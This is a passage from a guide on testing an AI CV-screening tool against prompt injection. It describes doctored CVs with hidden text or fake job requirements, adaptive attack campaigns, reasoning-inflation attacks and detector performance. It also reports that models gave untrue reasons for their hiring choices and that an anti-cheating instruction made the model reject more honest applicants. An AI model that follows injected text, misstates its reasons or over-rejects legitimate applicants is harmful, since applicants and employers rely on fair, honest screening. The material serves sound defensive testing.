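Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts with the same file are rarely independent, as NIST's agent-hijacking tests showed. The firm therefore submits 40 of its doctored CVs 25 times each and counts how many succeed at least once.

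Neither calculation gives an upper limit on how well an attacker can do by changing the attack after each failure. The 299 trials measure how often attacks like those in the set succeed, but such an attacker looks for one that isn't in the set. The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and an attacker who learns from failures can raise that chance.

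*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. The researchers attacked seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack between attempts. The third column below applies the formula for independent attempts to the success rate of the fixed injections.

| Model | Fixed attack | Formula, 64 attempts | Measured, up to 64 adaptive attempts |
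|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula's estimate is far too low for Kimi K2 and far too high for Sonnet 5, probably because some tasks resisted every version of the attack. The fixed test also wrongly ranked Kimi K2 as safer than Sonnet 5. A firm choosing a supplier based on fixed attacks could easily pick the less safe model.

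Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker with ten turns to learn from its failures initially did no better than ten independent first-turn attempts. A poor attacker can therefore make a tool look robust, so the firm needs to test its red team as well.

Kaur recommends checking the testers on a system known to be vulnerable. The firm could give them a copy of the CV tool with the defences removed. If they can't break that copy, their failure to break the real one is weak evidence that it is secure. Kaur also counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt depends on the last. If five independent campaigns all fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 45% per campaign. A small firm can't afford enough campaigns to bring that upper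 limit close to 1%, so it also has to limit what a successful attacker gains.

### Measuring the reasoning

The firm can't read the reasoning trace, but it can take three measurements from outside. These are its thresholds for all the tests:

| Measure | Illustrative threshold | What a failure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, per category | No successes in 299 trials | A fix and 299 new files |
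| Adaptive campaigns | None of five succeeds, and the same testers break the weakened copy at least four times in five | A fix and five new campaigns, or better testers |
| Decisions that change between equivalent applications | At most 2 percentage points more often than when the tool scores an identical file twice | No release until the firm finds and removes the cause |
| Reasoning length | At most 1% of doctored CVs use over three times the tokens of the clean version | A lower token limit, with unfinished cases sent to a recruiter |
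| Stated reasons | 98% of factual claims are true, and removing the main stated reason lowers the score in 90% of cases | No display of reasons, and no release, until a retest succeeds |

Two applications are logically equivalent if they give the same job-relevant facts. The firm can use the method in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), which presented each of 102 candidate profiles in five forms: the original, a wordier version, one in continuous prose, one polished by AI, and one with the kind of disorder that file conversion causes. The study rejected any version that lost a required fact or added an unsupported skill, which left 505 of 510. The firm can add versions in other file formats, since *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the same principle to documents in general.

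Counting changed decisions misses changes in order among applicants who all stay above or below 70. A rank correlation such as Kendall's τ captures these:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With 20 applicants there are 190 pairs. If five pairs swap order, τ is (185 − 5) / 190, or about 0.95. An unstable ranking shows that something other than qualifications affects the result. Applicants could learn to exploit this, although the instability alone doesn't prove an attack.

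When measuring reasoning length, the firm should compare each doctored CV with its own clean version. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes attacks that made models use 6.5 to 7 times as many reasoning tokens as normal questions did. But token use on normal questions also varied, from an average of 1,222 on one benchmark to 4,276 on another, so a single baseline for all CVs would cause false alarms.

The firm should also set a hard limit on reasoning for each application. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) favours such limits over detection, because these attacks can leave answer quality intact and several often escape detectors. Response times are worth recording too, because *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest supplier could report more than six times the real amount of reasoning and still pass one proposed audit.

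The firm checks whether the tool's stated reasons are true and whether they influenced its decision, because a reason can be true without having influenced the decision. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that when models chose between equally qualified candidates, they sometimes gave untrue reasons, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. Checking the reasons against the CV catches this. To test influence, the firm removes the qualification the tool gave as its main reason and scores the CV again. If the score doesn't fall, something else probably produced it.

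A threshold above 90% for this second part might be unrealistic. In a related test, Castleman and colleagues gave nine models pairs of CVs that differed by one relevant qualification. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose the better candidate in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on which model had written the CVs. Most errors were refusals to choose. Newer models may do better, so the firm should measure its own model's normal performance before setting the threshold.

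### Automated tests, human testers and cost

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends relying mainly on automated tests and keeping human experts for complex or new attacks. This suits the CV tool because software can submit the 1,196 doctored CVs overnight and resubmit them after every change, while people run the adaptive campaigns. The testers work on an isolated copy with invented applicants, and at least some of them had no part in building the tool.

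The review also warns about using a language model to judge whether an attack worked. In one study it cites, the share of harmful answers that a judge model missed rose by up to 24 percentage points when the style of the output changed. This matters mainly when the judge checks the CV tool's stated reasons, so a person reviews a sample of those verdicts.

Published cost figures cover only parts of such an exercise. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual red teaming as slow and expensive but give no prices. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found that automated penetration tests take minutes per target, though the target was a conventional computer system.

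The paired trials take 2,392 runs, the repeated attempts 1,000, and the tests of equivalence and stated reasons perhaps another 1,000. At an assumed five cents a run, the computing would cost about $220. Two testers working for three days on each of five campaigns would need 30 person-days. Labour therefore accounts for nearly all the cost, and running fewer automated trials would save the firm little.

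### Fixes, retest and release

In the first round, 11 of the 1,196 doctored CVs succeed, and nine of those use fake changes to the job requirements. The firm considers three fixes.

A general-purpose prompt-injection detector is the easiest to install, but Zhang and colleagues found that two such products caught only 5% and 7% of doctored CVs. A third caught 87% but flagged so many honest ones that fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. These products look for suspicious wording, but a hidden list of skills is worded like an ordinary one.

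The firm could also tell the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. When Mu and colleagues tried this, the share of ordinary applicants whom the model accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. Adding special training gave the best protection but reduced the share to 26.8%. Such a fix could harm more honest applicants than the attacks do, so the firm also has to retest with clean CVs.

The firm chooses to look for text that the software can extract but a reader can't see. The cheaper of Zhang and colleagues' two detectors works this way, and they estimate that it could check about 200,000 CVs for $20. About 14% of the CVs it flagged were false positives, often caused by decorative text or conversion errors, so the firm sends flagged CVs to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. The firm also sets the tool to take job requirements only from the employer's database.

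The retest uses 1,196 new files because the engineers have seen the old ones. Repeated retesting makes a lucky pass more likely. If a category's true success rate stays at 1%, the category has about a 5% chance of passing each round by luck and an 18% chance of passing at least one of four. An authority will be able to see in the technical file how many rounds the firm needed.

This time no doctored CV succeeds and the reasoning measures pass, but one of the five adaptive campaigns succeeds by using barely visible grey text. After another repair, the firm repeats the fixed tests and runs five new campaigns, and no attack succeeds. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would record this as no observed penetration under the tested conditions, which is a weaker claim than saying the tool is secure.

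To limit the damage, the firm therefore releases the tool on the condition that a recruiter reads the visible PDF of every shortlisted applicant before offering an interview, and it puts this condition in the instructions for use. This protects against hidden text that promotes a weak candidate, but not against an honest applicant being scored too low, so recruiters must also review a random sample of rejected CVs. The manager who signs the release decision sees the test results and a list of what the firm couldn't test.

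The decision covers one version of the model at one reasoning setting. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared responses to CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name, and found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations. A supplier's update could change the model's resistance to attack just as unexpectedly. If its contract with the supplier allows it, the firm keeps the old version running until the new one passes the same tests.
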